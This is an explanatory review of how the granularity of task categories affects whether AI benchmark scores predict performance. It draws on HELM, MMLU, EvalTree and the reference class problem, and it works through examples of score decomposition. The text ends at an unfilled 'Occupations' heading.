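# How finely should task domains be divided for AI capability claims to predict performance?

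## What does a capability claim predict?

A capability claim is a statement about how well an AI model does some kind of task, such as "this model scores 80% on mathematics" or the vaguer "this model can review contracts". Most such claims concern large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and carry out tasks that people describe in words. Most are also based on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Somebody runs the model on the benchmark, averages the results and publishes the average under a name such as "mathematics" or "legal reasoning".

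A domain's name matters because readers use it to guess how the model will do on tasks outside the benchmark. "Mathematics" covers both long division and research topology, so an average score on some of it may not predict performance on a particular part well. "Linear equations in one unknown" covers so little that the guess is probably good, but it is useful only to people who need to solve such equations. Granularity means how broad or narrow these categories are. Whether a category is fine enough depends on what someone wants to predict, which varies from person to person.

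### The parts of a claim

A complete capability claim states the model, the category of tasks, the level of performance and the test conditions. An example is "With its reasoning mode on and no calculator, model X answers 80% of secondary-school algebra questions correctly at the first attempt." Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks evaluators to state slightly more: the object they tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome they recorded and the period the claim covers. Reynolds wants the population defined by a rule that determines which cases count. "Legal tasks" is too vague for this, because a benchmark and a law firm can use the phrase for very different work.

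Test conditions can matter as much as the task category. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) reports that one change to a model's instructions raised its accuracy at classifying users' intentions by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in another and had no effect in a third. The paper describes a test system at the software company EPAM that compares two results only when the dataset version and the evaluation set-up match.

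Capability claims come from developers releasing models, vendors selling products, and academics publishing papers. Reynolds recounts that vendors of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucination (invented or unsupported content), but a later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 academic papers that evaluate LLMs and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a class, although the experiments tested particular models. Only 18.4% of the full papers gave the date of the evaluation. Of the full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. Much of this literature therefore makes claims without specifying the model and conditions, a problem that arises before the question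 of whether the task category is too broad.

People who use capability claims usually want to know more than a test result. Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark. They care whether a system can do mathematics, because they may want it to file taxes or teach children. Organisations want to know, more specifically, which tasks to give to a machine and which to leave with staff.

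### Capability and performance

People infer a model's capability from its performance, which is what it did on certain items on a certain occasion. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical definition on which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

A test score can understate or overstate what a model can do. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, one not yet trained to follow instructions, that cannot answer a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs in the required format. The probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may still show the competence the test was meant to measure. A model may also have seen the test questions during training and reproduce the answers from memory, so that a high score overstates how well it can answer new questions.

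Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, trace the trouble to an assumption that evaluators borrow, mostly without stating it, from the testing of people. Classical test theory treats a score as a true value plus random error, and random error shrinks as the items accumulate. For an LLM they write the result on item *i* as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here θᵢ is the model's underlying level on the item and εᵢ is random error. The terms between them are systematic shifts caused by the wording of the question (xᵢ), settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's output (h), and the surrounding context (c). If an evaluator keeps the same settings and context throughout, r(h) and g(c) are the same on every item, so averaging over more items does not remove them. This is a practical reason to state the settings and context in the claim.

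A single failure is weak evidence for similar reasons. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a failed item as an observation and uses the word "capability" only for a stable pattern across groups of similar items. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) also holds that evaluators have to infer a capability from varied performance data. Both proposals leave open how similar items must be to be grouped together, which is the question of granularity.

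### From mathematics down to one item

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars and notebooks cost 5, and Maya buys 12 of them for 46 dollars. How many are notebooks? The answer is five. This question belongs to mathematics, within mathematics to algebra, and within algebra to word problems, where the solver has to get the equations out of a story. The only narrower division is the question itself.

A claim at any of these levels gives a forecast for Maya's notebooks, but the forecasts may differ. A model might solve 80% of mathematics items, 90% of algebra items and 75% of algebra word problems. Even at the finest level, the forecast is a success rate rather than a yes or no, because LLMs commonly produce answers with some randomness and can solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore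 gives each task its own probability of success. In one example, a system succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% of the time on another, and the easier task makes up a quarter of the work. The average success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%, which doesn't match the rate on either task.

### Four predictions from one score

People ask capability claims to predict at least four things, and each calls for its own measure of success.

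- **Which of two models does better in a category.** Rank correlation measures how closely the predicted order of a set of models matches their actual order: 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation, −1 for the reverse.
- **A model's success rate in a subcategory.** Absolute error is the gap between the predicted rate and the observed one, whichever is larger.
- **Which items the model will fail.** AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
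- **How the model will do in a category nobody has tested.** Absolute error serves here too, on categories that the forecaster has not seen. So does calibration: forecasts are well calibrated if, among all the cases with a forecast of 80%, about 80% turn out to be successes.

Good calibration does not imply a good AUC. Someone who forecasts an 80% chance of success on every item of a test where the model scores 80% is perfectly calibrated but has an AUC of 0.5.

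Suppose that two models each score 80% on a mathematics test with four parts of 100 items each, and that luck did not affect either score.

| Part | Model A | Model B | Error of "80%" for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| Algebra | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Geometry | 80 | 75 | 5 |
| Probability | 80 | 60 | 20 |

A buyer choosing between A and B learns from the headline score that they tie overall, but they differ in every part of the test. B leads in arithmetic and algebra, and A leads in geometry and probability. The 80% score exactly predicts A's success rate in each part, but it is off by an average of 12.5 points for B. The error is largest in probability, where 80% overstates B's success rate.

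The headline score can't predict which items either model will fail, because it gives every item the same chance of failure. Using the score for each part instead raises the AUC for B from 0.5 to 0.73, because half of B's 80 failures are on probability items. It doesn't improve the predictions for A.

A's failures may still follow a pattern. Suppose that each part contains 20 word problems, and that A misses all of them and solves everything else. A would score 80% on every part, so dividing the test by subject would not reveal the pattern. But a predictor that used only the label "word problem" would separate A's successes from its failures perfectly, with an AUC of 1. A coarser division can therefore predict performance better than a finer one if its categories better separate the problems the model solves from those it misses.

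Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, use a high jumper to show why a capability level predicts more than a success rate. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is enough to predict the result at three, but knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts predicts little unless we also know how high the bars were. They consider predictable performance more valuable to an organisation than accuracy. A weaker system whose failures follow identifiable features of the task is easier to deploy than a stronger one that fails unpredictably, because staff can check the work where it is likely to go wrong.

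A model's average score on a benchmark can stay steady even when its scores on individual items change. Reynolds cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 model-benchmark pairs, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, while the median of the typical change in a single item's score, up or down, was 6.8 points. Most of the item changes cancelled out in the average.

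For an untested category such as trigonometry, the natural guess for A is 80%, its score on all four tested parts. B's scores ranged from 60% to 95%, so its forecast depends on which part trigonometry most resembles. A's equal scores could still mislead, because A will miss every trigonometry question if they are all story problems. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish the average on the benchmark's own tasks from the average on the wider population of tasks, which evaluators easily confuse. Repeated attempts at the same items can make the estimate of the benchmark average as precise as needed, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about unsampled tasks.

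If the test had contained no word problems, A would have scored 100%, and "good at mathematics" and "good at mathematics written in symbols" would have fitted the results equally well. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only for word problems. Reynolds takes this argument from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who observed that the same evidence always fits several generalisations that disagree about the next case. AI evaluators can address this by varying the feature in doubt, since success on any number of further symbolic questions would still fit both descriptions.

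### The reference class problem

Forecasting a single item from a category score runs into the reference class problem, which philosophers of probability have discussed since the nineteenth century. To estimate the chance that a particular person will die within a year, an insurer looks at the death rate among similar people. But the person belongs to many groups, by age, occupation or medical history, and the groups have different death rates, so it is unclear which rate gives the person's chance.

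Hans Reichenbach, who understood probabilities as frequencies, gave the advice that most later writers start from. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, summarises it as using the most specific class for which one has reliable and reasonably precise statistics. These two requirements conflict because each step towards a more specific class leaves less data. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, note that if an insurer insists on people who match the client in every respect, the class is empty.

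Worse, the classes need not be nested. Roth and Tolbert discuss a much-used example about a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying, but only 10% of the former Boy Scouts and a third of the Canadians did. Alfred is both a former Boy Scout and a Canadian. The two groups' rates conflict, neither group contains the other, and Alfred is the only person in both, so their overlap provides no other data for predicting whether he paid.

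Maya's notebooks are in much the same position. Model B solves 90% of algebra items. Suppose that it solves 65% of the 80 word problems spread over the whole test. The question is both an algebra item and a word problem, so which rate applies? Reichenbach's advice points to the overlap, the 20 algebra word problems, of which B solved, say, 15. Dropping the assumption that scores are exact, 15 out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%, wide enough to hold both of the rates it was supposed to decide between. A narrower class still, such as algebra word problems about shopping, might contain two items. (When the narrower class is nevertheless worth using is a matter of calculation, and depends on how much the classes really differ.)

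Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief, or as a tendency in the system itself, instead of a frequency does not generally avoid the problem, because versions of the other main interpretations of probability have reference class problems of their own. A subjective forecast that B will probably manage Maya's question still depends on some view of what sort of question it is.

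Philosophers have not agreed on what to do when two classes conflict and their overlap has no good data. Thorn attributes to Reichenbach and to common opinion the view that no inference is possible, and argues against it. Roth and Tolbert concede that a single case may have no uniquely right answer, but show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many forecasts. If two forecasters disagree substantially on a good share of the cases, we can take the cases where one forecaster's prediction is much higher than the other's and compare each forecaster's average prediction with the average outcome. These averages are far apart, so the outcomes cannot be close to both, and at least one forecaster has to revise. Repeating this brings the forecasts together, and each revision reduces the squared error.

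For example, a forecaster who works from subject labels gives Model A an 80% chance of success on every item, while one who looks for word problems gives it 0% on those and 100% on the rest. The outcomes on the word problems clearly refute the first forecaster. When forecasters disagree less sharply, the method needs far more data. In a worked case that starts from fairly accurate forecasts, Roth and Tolbert calculate that agreement within five percentage points on 95% of cases could require up to 34,000 observations, which is 85 times the length of the test imagined here. Two forecasters who agree on almost all cases may still disagree about Maya's notebooks.

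## How do existing evaluations divide up tasks?

Evaluators usually have to choose their categories before they have any results to guide them. Some base the categories on how people use models, others on school subjects or professions, and others on psychology. More recently, researchers have had language models sort test items into categories. Most of these schemes are meant to cover a field, and few of their designers have checked whether a score in one category predicts results on other tasks with the same label.

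*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) covers 14,767 papers that introduce or update an LLM evaluation, submitted between January 2022 and August 2026. Wang sorted them into 13 broad domains, and a paper could belong to several. Of the papers from the first eight months of 2026, 39.0% had a general or cross-domain label, 19.7% dealt with software, 12.8% with healthcare and 9.2% with mathematics and formal reasoning. Professional domains are growing fast, with healthcare papers rising from 174 in the first eight months of 2024 to 736 in the same months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of papers testing agents, which are models that use tools or take actions in some environment, rose from 9.0% to 28.3%. A language model assigned all these labels. Wang confirmed that 99 of 100 sampled papers belonged in the collection, but that check did not cover the domain labels.

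### Use cases

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani et al., 2022) presents HELM, a suite of tests from Stanford University that starts from use cases. It defines a scenario as a combination of a task, a domain and a language. The task is what the model has to do, such as summarising or answering questions. The domain is the kind of text, which the paper describes by its genre, its period, and the people who wrote it or whom it concerns. Examples include answering questions about present-day clinical notes written by doctors in English, and detecting toxicity in Arabic tweets from Egypt.

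Holistic Evaluation of Language Models lists the standard tasks from each track of a large 2022 conference on language processing and keeps those that users meet directly: question answering, information retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection. It then adds a mixed group of text classification tasks. The paper concedes that all such divisions "can be made coarser and finer". Specialists in question answering, for instance, would split that task further.

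Combining six tasks, ten genres, five groups of writers and three periods would make 900 scenarios in English alone, which is too many to test. Liang and colleagues therefore designed HELM to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately, with a core of 16 scenarios, nine of them question answering. They acknowledge that this may miss interactions, for example in toxicity detection for text by marginalised groups. A model might detect toxicity well in most text, and summarise text by such a group well, but fail to detect toxicity in that group's writing.

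Another 26 scenarios test narrower skills and risks, such as reasoning or copying copyrighted text. For the core scenarios, HELM reports up to seven measures, including accuracy, calibration and toxicity, so each model gets a table of results instead of one score. The taxonomy also makes gaps visible. Liang and colleagues list clinical, financial, educational and customer-service text among the missing genres, and they had no results broken down by writers' age or social class.

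HELM made models easier to compare. Before it, the average model had published results on 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. Liang and colleagues raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions. But they chose the scenarios for coverage, economy and relevance to users, not for whether a model's result in one scenario predicts its result in a neighbouring one. Test conditions also affect scores. OPT, a model from Meta, scored 79.1% on a test of everyday inference when given each possible answer separately, and 30.2% when given all the answers together.

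The word "scenario" is also used at different levels of detail. One of HELM's 16 core scenarios is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, but Liang and colleagues also call MMLU's anatomy questions a scenario. *VHELM* (2024), which extends HELM's approach to models that take images as well as text, likewise calls the accounting questions of a larger test a scenario.

Later versions of HELM are smaller. *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) lists the ten scenarios of HELM Lite under seven headings: general knowledge, science, medicine, law, story comprehension, translation and mathematical reasoning. Medicine and law have one dataset each. The paper's "science" heading includes two versions of NaturalQuestions, a set of questions people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia, so the score is a poor guide to how a model would do in physics. HELM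 Capabilities, a 2025 version, tests five capabilities with one dataset each, and its "reasoning" score comes from a set of difficult science questions.

### Subjects and professional tasks

Dividing tasks by subject is the most familiar scheme, since schools and universities are organised the same way. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, an average of roughly 250 per subject. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of very hard academic questions, has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, an average of fewer than 25 per subject.

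A subject label describes a question's topic but gives little indication of what answering it requires. One MMLU anatomy question asks for the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state, which only requires remembering the word "homeostasis". A question about which nerve an injured patient has damaged would also count as anatomy, but answering it would require several steps of inference. Both tests were designed for breadth, and other researchers have examined whether the subjects behave as separate categories.

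MedHELM, a medical counterpart to HELM from 2025, divides its field by the work that people do. Its five broad categories are clinical decision support, writing clinical notes, communication with patients, help with research, and administration. These are divided into 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. Its designers developed the scheme with 29 clinicians, who checked whether the classification made sense and covered medical work. This is an advantage over a list drawn up by computer scientists, because hospital staff can recognise their own tasks in it. But clinicians may agree that two tasks are similar work even though a model does one well and the other badly. The suite also has only about 35 benchmarks, so most of the 121 tasks have no dataset of their own, and performance on them has to be predicted from the subcategory's score.

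### What benchmarks report about their parts

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how ordinary benchmarks handle these choices. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. Reviewers who coded the same paper agreed moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the percentages are approximate.

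About 80% of the benchmarks give scores for subsets of their items, although a subset may be a level of difficulty rather than a subject or skill. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so at least six in ten benchmarks publish subset scores without them, which makes it harder for readers to judge whether the differences between subsets are real.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of benchmarks define the target ability, and they considered about half of those definitions contested. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the designers describe the ability as made up of several parts. Most of these benchmarks measure the parts separately, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

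About half of the papers (53.4%) offer some evidence that the benchmark is valid, but this can be as little as an argument that the tasks resemble real ones. For someone who wants to use the score for a forecast, the most important evidence is a comparison with results from a more realistic setting. The reviewers recorded just 23 benchmarks whose designers made this comparison, and classed another 119 as realistic in themselves.

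Two of their examples show that a benchmark can test less than its label suggests. The first is GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics word problems like the one about Maya's notebooks. Its designers present it as a test of multi-step mathematical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, but find it much less clear that it measures logical reasoning, since the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. They suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. The second is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model will do with larger numbers.

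### Abilities borrowed from psychology

A model may fail a reasoning test because it reasons poorly or because it lost track of something it read earlier. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) argue that a list of tasks can't distinguish these explanations. They propose a taxonomy of 14 abilities, arranged in three layers and divided into 91 subskills. They drew the taxonomy from textbooks and research on human cognition and adapted it to what an observer can see in a model's output.

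| Layer | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Primitive | Perception, attention, memory |
| Constructed | Literal meaning in language, meaning in context, reasoning, emotion, theory of mind (working out what others believe and want) |
| Integrative | Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), social reasoning, planning and decisions, creativity, cultural competence, moral reasoning |

The layers reflect a hypothesis that some abilities support others. Moral reasoning in humans, for example, draws on theory of mind, because judging an act often means judging what the person intended. If the same held for LLMs, a poor score on theory of mind would suggest that a model might also do poorly on moral questions that nobody had tested.

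Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested this, and suggest training a model on a lower ability to see whether the higher one improves. They start from the observation that LLMs can succeed at work people find advanced but do poorly at counting or simple symbol manipulation, which people find easy. If LLMs don't follow the human order of difficulty, they may not follow the human pattern of lower abilities supporting higher ones either.

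They did use the taxonomy to map research. They screened 31,505 papers from four conferences between 2023 and 2025, kept the 15,934 that deal with LLMs, and had three language models label the abilities each paper studies, with a fourth to decide where the labels differed. Two experts who labelled a sample of 50 papers agreed fairly well. The mapping counts all kinds of LLM research, so it shows which abilities researchers study, and only indirectly what benchmarks cover.

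The papers cover the abilities very unevenly. Of all the papers, 22.3% directly studied literal meaning in language and 21.3% directly studied reasoning, while six of the 14 abilities, including theory of mind and moral reasoning, each appeared in fewer than 2%. Coverage is also uneven within abilities. Of the papers on attention, 99.3% study selective attention (picking out relevant information), but only 21.9% study sustaining attention over time. Every paper on moral reasoning deals with moral judgement, but only 11% deal with acting on it. Someone who reads that a model has good "attention" or "moral reasoning" should therefore suspect that the evidence comes from one subskill.

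The mapping also shows that researchers study theory of mind and social reasoning together about 31 times as often as chance would predict. This reflects researchers' interests and doesn't support the hypothesis, because models that do well at one of these abilities may or may not do well at the other.

### Categories built by machine

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *EvalTree* that any fixed level of detail can be too broad to locate a problem or too specific to be informative. Their program arranges the items of a benchmark in a tree, which it builds in four steps, and then chooses the level of detail separately for each branch.

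1. A language model reads each item with its solution and writes a phrase for the skill required, leaving out the particulars of the question. For Maya's notebooks this might be "setting up and solving two linear equations from a description".
2. A second model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings have similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into between two and ten groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. It then divides each group in the same way, and continues until it reaches single items or finds no sensible division.
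4. Starting from the bottom, a language model describes each group by summing up the descriptions of the groups inside it.

Each item goes in only one branch, so Maya's question has to go under either linear equations or word problems, even though it belongs to both.

To find a model's weaknesses, the user sets an accuracy threshold, say 60%. The program reports a group as a weakness if the model's accuracy is significantly below the threshold, given the number of items, both in that group and in every sufficiently large group directly inside it. Suppose a model produces the following results.

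| Group | Items | Correct | Significantly below 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 200 | 100 | Yes |
| Equations in symbols | 100 | 75 | No |
| Word problems | 100 | 25 | Yes |
| Word problems about prices | 50 | 13 | Yes |
| Word problems about ages | 50 | 12 | Yes |

The model is weak at algebra overall, but the program does not report algebra as a weakness because the model solves symbolic equations well. It reports word problems instead, and does not divide them further because the model does about as badly on problems about prices as on problems about ages. The right level of detail thus depends on where the model's results differ, and another model could get a coarser or finer label from the same tree.

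By default, the program considers groups of five or more items, and with a 60% threshold, a group of five counts as a weakness only if the model gets all five wrong. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the many tests they run on each tree, so some of the reported weaknesses may be due to chance.

Zeng and colleagues used new problems to check the weaknesses they had found. They randomly divided 5,000 competition problems from the MATH benchmark, using 4,000 to build the tree of skills and keeping 1,000 for testing. They then used a language model to identify which test problems required each skill on the list of weaknesses. The two models they examined did worse on these problems than on those selected by two rival methods, one of which sorts items into a flat list of 20 categories. The methods ranked the same way on a set of real conversations with chatbots.

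They also tested whether the categories carry over to other benchmarks by placing each CollegeMath question in the nearest group of the tree they had built from MATH. Accuracy was generally below the threshold for questions in weak branches and above it for those in strong ones. In a further experiment, a small Llama model trained on problems chosen to target its identified weaknesses gained 2.5 times as much accuracy on MATH as one trained on general mathematics problems.

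Of the schemes described here, EvalTree has by far the best evidence that its categories predict performance, measured as the success rate in a subcategory. But Zeng and colleagues compared their method with other automatic ways of finding weaknesses, and it remains unclear how much it improves on the subject labels that come with a benchmark. A model may also score low in a subcategory just because the questions are hard. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, solved 75.1% of the MATH problems on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that involve trigonometry. If most models also score lower on the trigonometry problems, the difference reflects the difficulty of the questions more than a particular weakness of GPT-4o mini.

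A model can even look weak in a branch because of how answers are scored. Zeng and colleagues applied the program to Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In a branch about inclusive and ethical communication, two small models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4. The branch contained many toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer the models that complied. A reader who didn't look at the requests would have concluded that GPT-4 was bad at ethical communication.

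SCAN (2026), like EvalTree, clusters users' requests, while SkillVerse (2025) organises models' errors. Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *COMPREHEND* and think the labels in such trees are too vague. Their program works from the bottom up. It pairs the most similar requests, has a language model write the most specific request that each pair has in common, and repeats the process with those common requests until one remains. For example, one user wants a small neural network and another wants a longer abstract about detecting network intrusions. Their common request is a technical document that explains how neural networks are structured.

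On 256 requests from WildBench, a set of difficult requests by real users, the resulting descriptions averaged 22 words, compared with six for EvalTree. They also fitted the requests better. Balakrishnan and colleagues took two random requests from each group and had a language model estimate how much of the group's description applied to each. The estimate for the worse-fitting request averaged 41.7%, compared with 22.6% for EvalTree. When the researchers asked EvalTree for longer descriptions, its average fell to 17.6%, so length alone did not produce the better fit. However, judging whether a description fits a request is partly subjective. Two human judges' ratings correlated at only 0.12, and at 0.31 after the researchers removed poor-quality ratings.

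Balakrishnan and colleagues also tested whether the categories help to predict scores. They gave a language model the tree for 64 requests, with the evaluated model's average score in each group, and asked it for a report of about a thousand words. The same language model then used the report to predict the score on each request. For Llama-2 7B, an old and small model, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.45 with COMPREHEND and 0.36 with EvalTree. For Gemma 7B, the correlations were almost equal, at 0.20 and 0.19. But the tree was built from these same 64 requests, and their scores had gone into the averages. The experiment therefore measures how much of the known results a report preserves, not whether the categories predict scores on new requests.

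## How much does performance vary inside one category?

A model's scores in different subjects of the same benchmark can be 60 percentage points apart. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (Lin, Frei and de la Peña, 2026) tested six small open models on all 14,042 questions of MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The standard deviation in the table is roughly how many percentage points a model's score in a typical subject differs from its average.

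| Model | Average over subjects | Lowest subject | Highest subject | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 24.6% | 64.6% | 9.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 22.1% | 81.2% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 26.5% | 87.2% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 33.6% | 82.9% | 11.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 39.0% | 95.3% | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 45.0% | 93.8% | 12.3 |

Someone who uses Qwen3 8B's average to predict its score in a particular subject will typically be off by about 12 points.

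Questions within a subject also differ. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions. In marketing, more than half of the models got any given question right. On most questions in high-school mathematics and abstract algebra, fewer than half did. The analysis excluded "miscellaneous", one of the 57 subjects, because its questions had too little in common to form a category.

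A raw spread usually exaggerates how specific a model's strengths and weaknesses are to that model, because some subjects are harder for every model and some scores are high or low by luck.

### The parts of a score

A model's score in a subject is the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model's level + shared difficulty + model-specific variation + sampling noise

The overall mean is the average over all models and subjects. A model's level is its own average minus the overall mean. Shared difficulty is the average of all models in a subject minus the overall mean, so it is negative for hard subjects. Sampling noise is chance variation in which questions the test contains and how the model answers them. Model-specific variation is whatever remains.

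Suppose that two models take a test in three subjects, and that luck plays no part.

| | History | Law | Mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 90 | 75 | 75 | 80 |
| Model D | 80 | 65 | 35 | 60 |
| Average | 85 | 70 | 55 | 70 |

The overall mean is 70. C's level is 10 points above the mean and D's is 10 below. Shared difficulty raises both models' scores by 15 points in history, has no effect in law, and lowers them by 15 in mathematics. If these were the only parts, C would score 95, 80 and 65, and D would score 75, 60 and 45. Subtracting these figures from the actual scores leaves the model-specific variation.

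| | History | Law | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | −5 | −5 | +10 |
| Model D | +5 | +5 | −10 |

Model C scores highest in history, but slightly lower than its overall level implies. Its relative strength is mathematics, where it scores 15 points lower than in history but higher than its overall level implies. Only model-specific variation shows this kind of relative strength.

Shared difficulty can't change the ranking of models that take the same questions, but it matters for forecasting a model's success rate in a subject. Forecasters can estimate it from other models' results. If a new model scores 85 in history and 70 in law, matching the average of C and D, the natural forecast for mathematics is their average there, 55. The new model's own average so far, 77.5, would be a much worse guess.

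With only two models, the model-specific parts are always equal in size and opposite in sign, so the table can't show whether C is unusually good at mathematics or D is unusually bad. Settling that would take results from more models. Results from a single model can't separate shared difficulty from that model's own strengths.

Percentages also compress differences near 100%, so statisticians often compare odds, the ratio of successes to failures. A model that scores 98% has odds of 49 to 1, which is 5.4 times the odds of a model that scores 90% (9 to 1). The odds at 70% are also 5.4 times the odds at 30%. An 8-point gap in an easy subject and a 40-point gap in a hard one can therefore reflect the same difference in level, but a calculation in percentage points would wrongly count part of the 40 points as model-specific.

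Noise is harder to remove because a single set of results mixes it with model-specific variation. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) studied benchmarks graded by a language model and ran every grading three times to measure the noise. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were identical because the service was returning stored responses instead of running the grader again, which made the noise look like zero. Even genuine repeats don't measure the noise that comes from the choice of questions, so researchers also have to compare different questions from the same subject.

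### Subjects

For MMLU, Lin and colleagues split each subject's questions into random halves 500 times and checked whether the subjects that a model found easy in one half were also easy in the other. Within each of four broad fields, such as the humanities, the average correlation between the halves ranged from 0.66 to 0.95, depending on the model and the field. If luck explained the differences between subjects, the correlations would be near zero. The subjects are also large enough to limit the effect of luck. The median subject in the data of Xie and colleagues has 173 questions, so a model that answers 70% of them correctly has a standard error of about 3.5 points, well below the standard deviations in the first table.

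Most of the spread is therefore real, but the standard deviations alone don't show how much of it is shared across models and how much is specific to each model. They do show that at least one of these parts must differ among the six models. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B have almost equal averages. If shared difficulty explained all of the spread, they would have nearly the same score in every subject and nearly the same standard deviation, but Gemma's is 5 points larger. Luck adds about equally to both because they answered the same questions, so Qwen must do relatively well in some subjects where Gemma does badly, or the reverse.

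In the larger collection of models, such differences seem modest in most subjects. Xie and colleagues correlated the models' scores for every pair of subjects and found a median of 0.916, with a range from 0.489 to 0.991. These correlations don't depend on the average score in each subject, so they aren't affected when one subject is harder for all the models. At the median correlation, scores in one subject account for 84% of the variance between models in the other. The remaining 16% includes both model-specific variation and noise.

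That 16% would probably be a larger share for someone choosing between leading models. The models in the collection range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, so they differ hugely in level. In addition, 98% of them are community variants of a fairly small number of originals, and variants of the same original probably have similar strengths. Separately developed models of about the same level may differ more in their strengths.

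Model rankings in quantitative subjects match the overall ranking least well. Xie and colleagues compared the ranking of models in each subject with an overall ranking. The rank correlation was above 0.98 in many psychology, history and medicine subjects, but 0.886 in high-school mathematics, 0.847 in abstract algebra and 0.442 in college mathematics. Some of this may be noise, because hard questions with four possible answers leave many models close to guessing. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) found that 46 of the 100 abstract algebra questions did not distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. Still, several quantitative subjects depart from the overall ranking in a similar way, which is unlikely to happen by chance across separate sets of questions.

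*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) shows how shared difficulty can look like a difference in subject skills. A statistical pattern in 24 models' answers to multiple-choice questions appeared to group the questions by subject, which accounted for 21% of the variation. With the effect of each question's difficulty removed, the grouping was no stronger than chance. This analysis was added after the main results, and 24 models are too few to rule out small subject effects.

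Narrower subjects bring the same difficulty with fewer questions. *SKYLENAGE Technical Report* (2025) compares models on seven areas of competition mathematics and draws attention to large gaps in some of them. The model it calls "the flagship" beat a Grok model by these margins:

| Area | Flagship | Grok | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 92.9% | 71.4% | 21.5 |
| Probability | 83.3% | 50.0% | 33.3 |
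| Number theory | 81.0% | 52.4% | 28.6 |

The flagship's overall lead averages 27.8 points. After subtracting that lead and the difficulty shared by both models, the flagship is 3.2 points below expectation in combinatorics, 2.8 above in probability and 0.4 above in number theory. The combinatorics percentages would fit 13 correct answers out of 14 for the flagship and 10 for the other model, in which case one question is worth about 7 points. The results show that the flagship is much better in all three areas, but they give almost no evidence that it's especially good at any of them.

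In geometry, a Qwen model beat the flagship by 75.0% to 68.8%. The scores would fit 12 and 11 correct answers out of 16, so the reversal may rest on one question. If so, it is weak evidence of model-specific variation, which a reversal would normally indicate because level and shared difficulty can't change the order of two models from one area to another.

### Occupations

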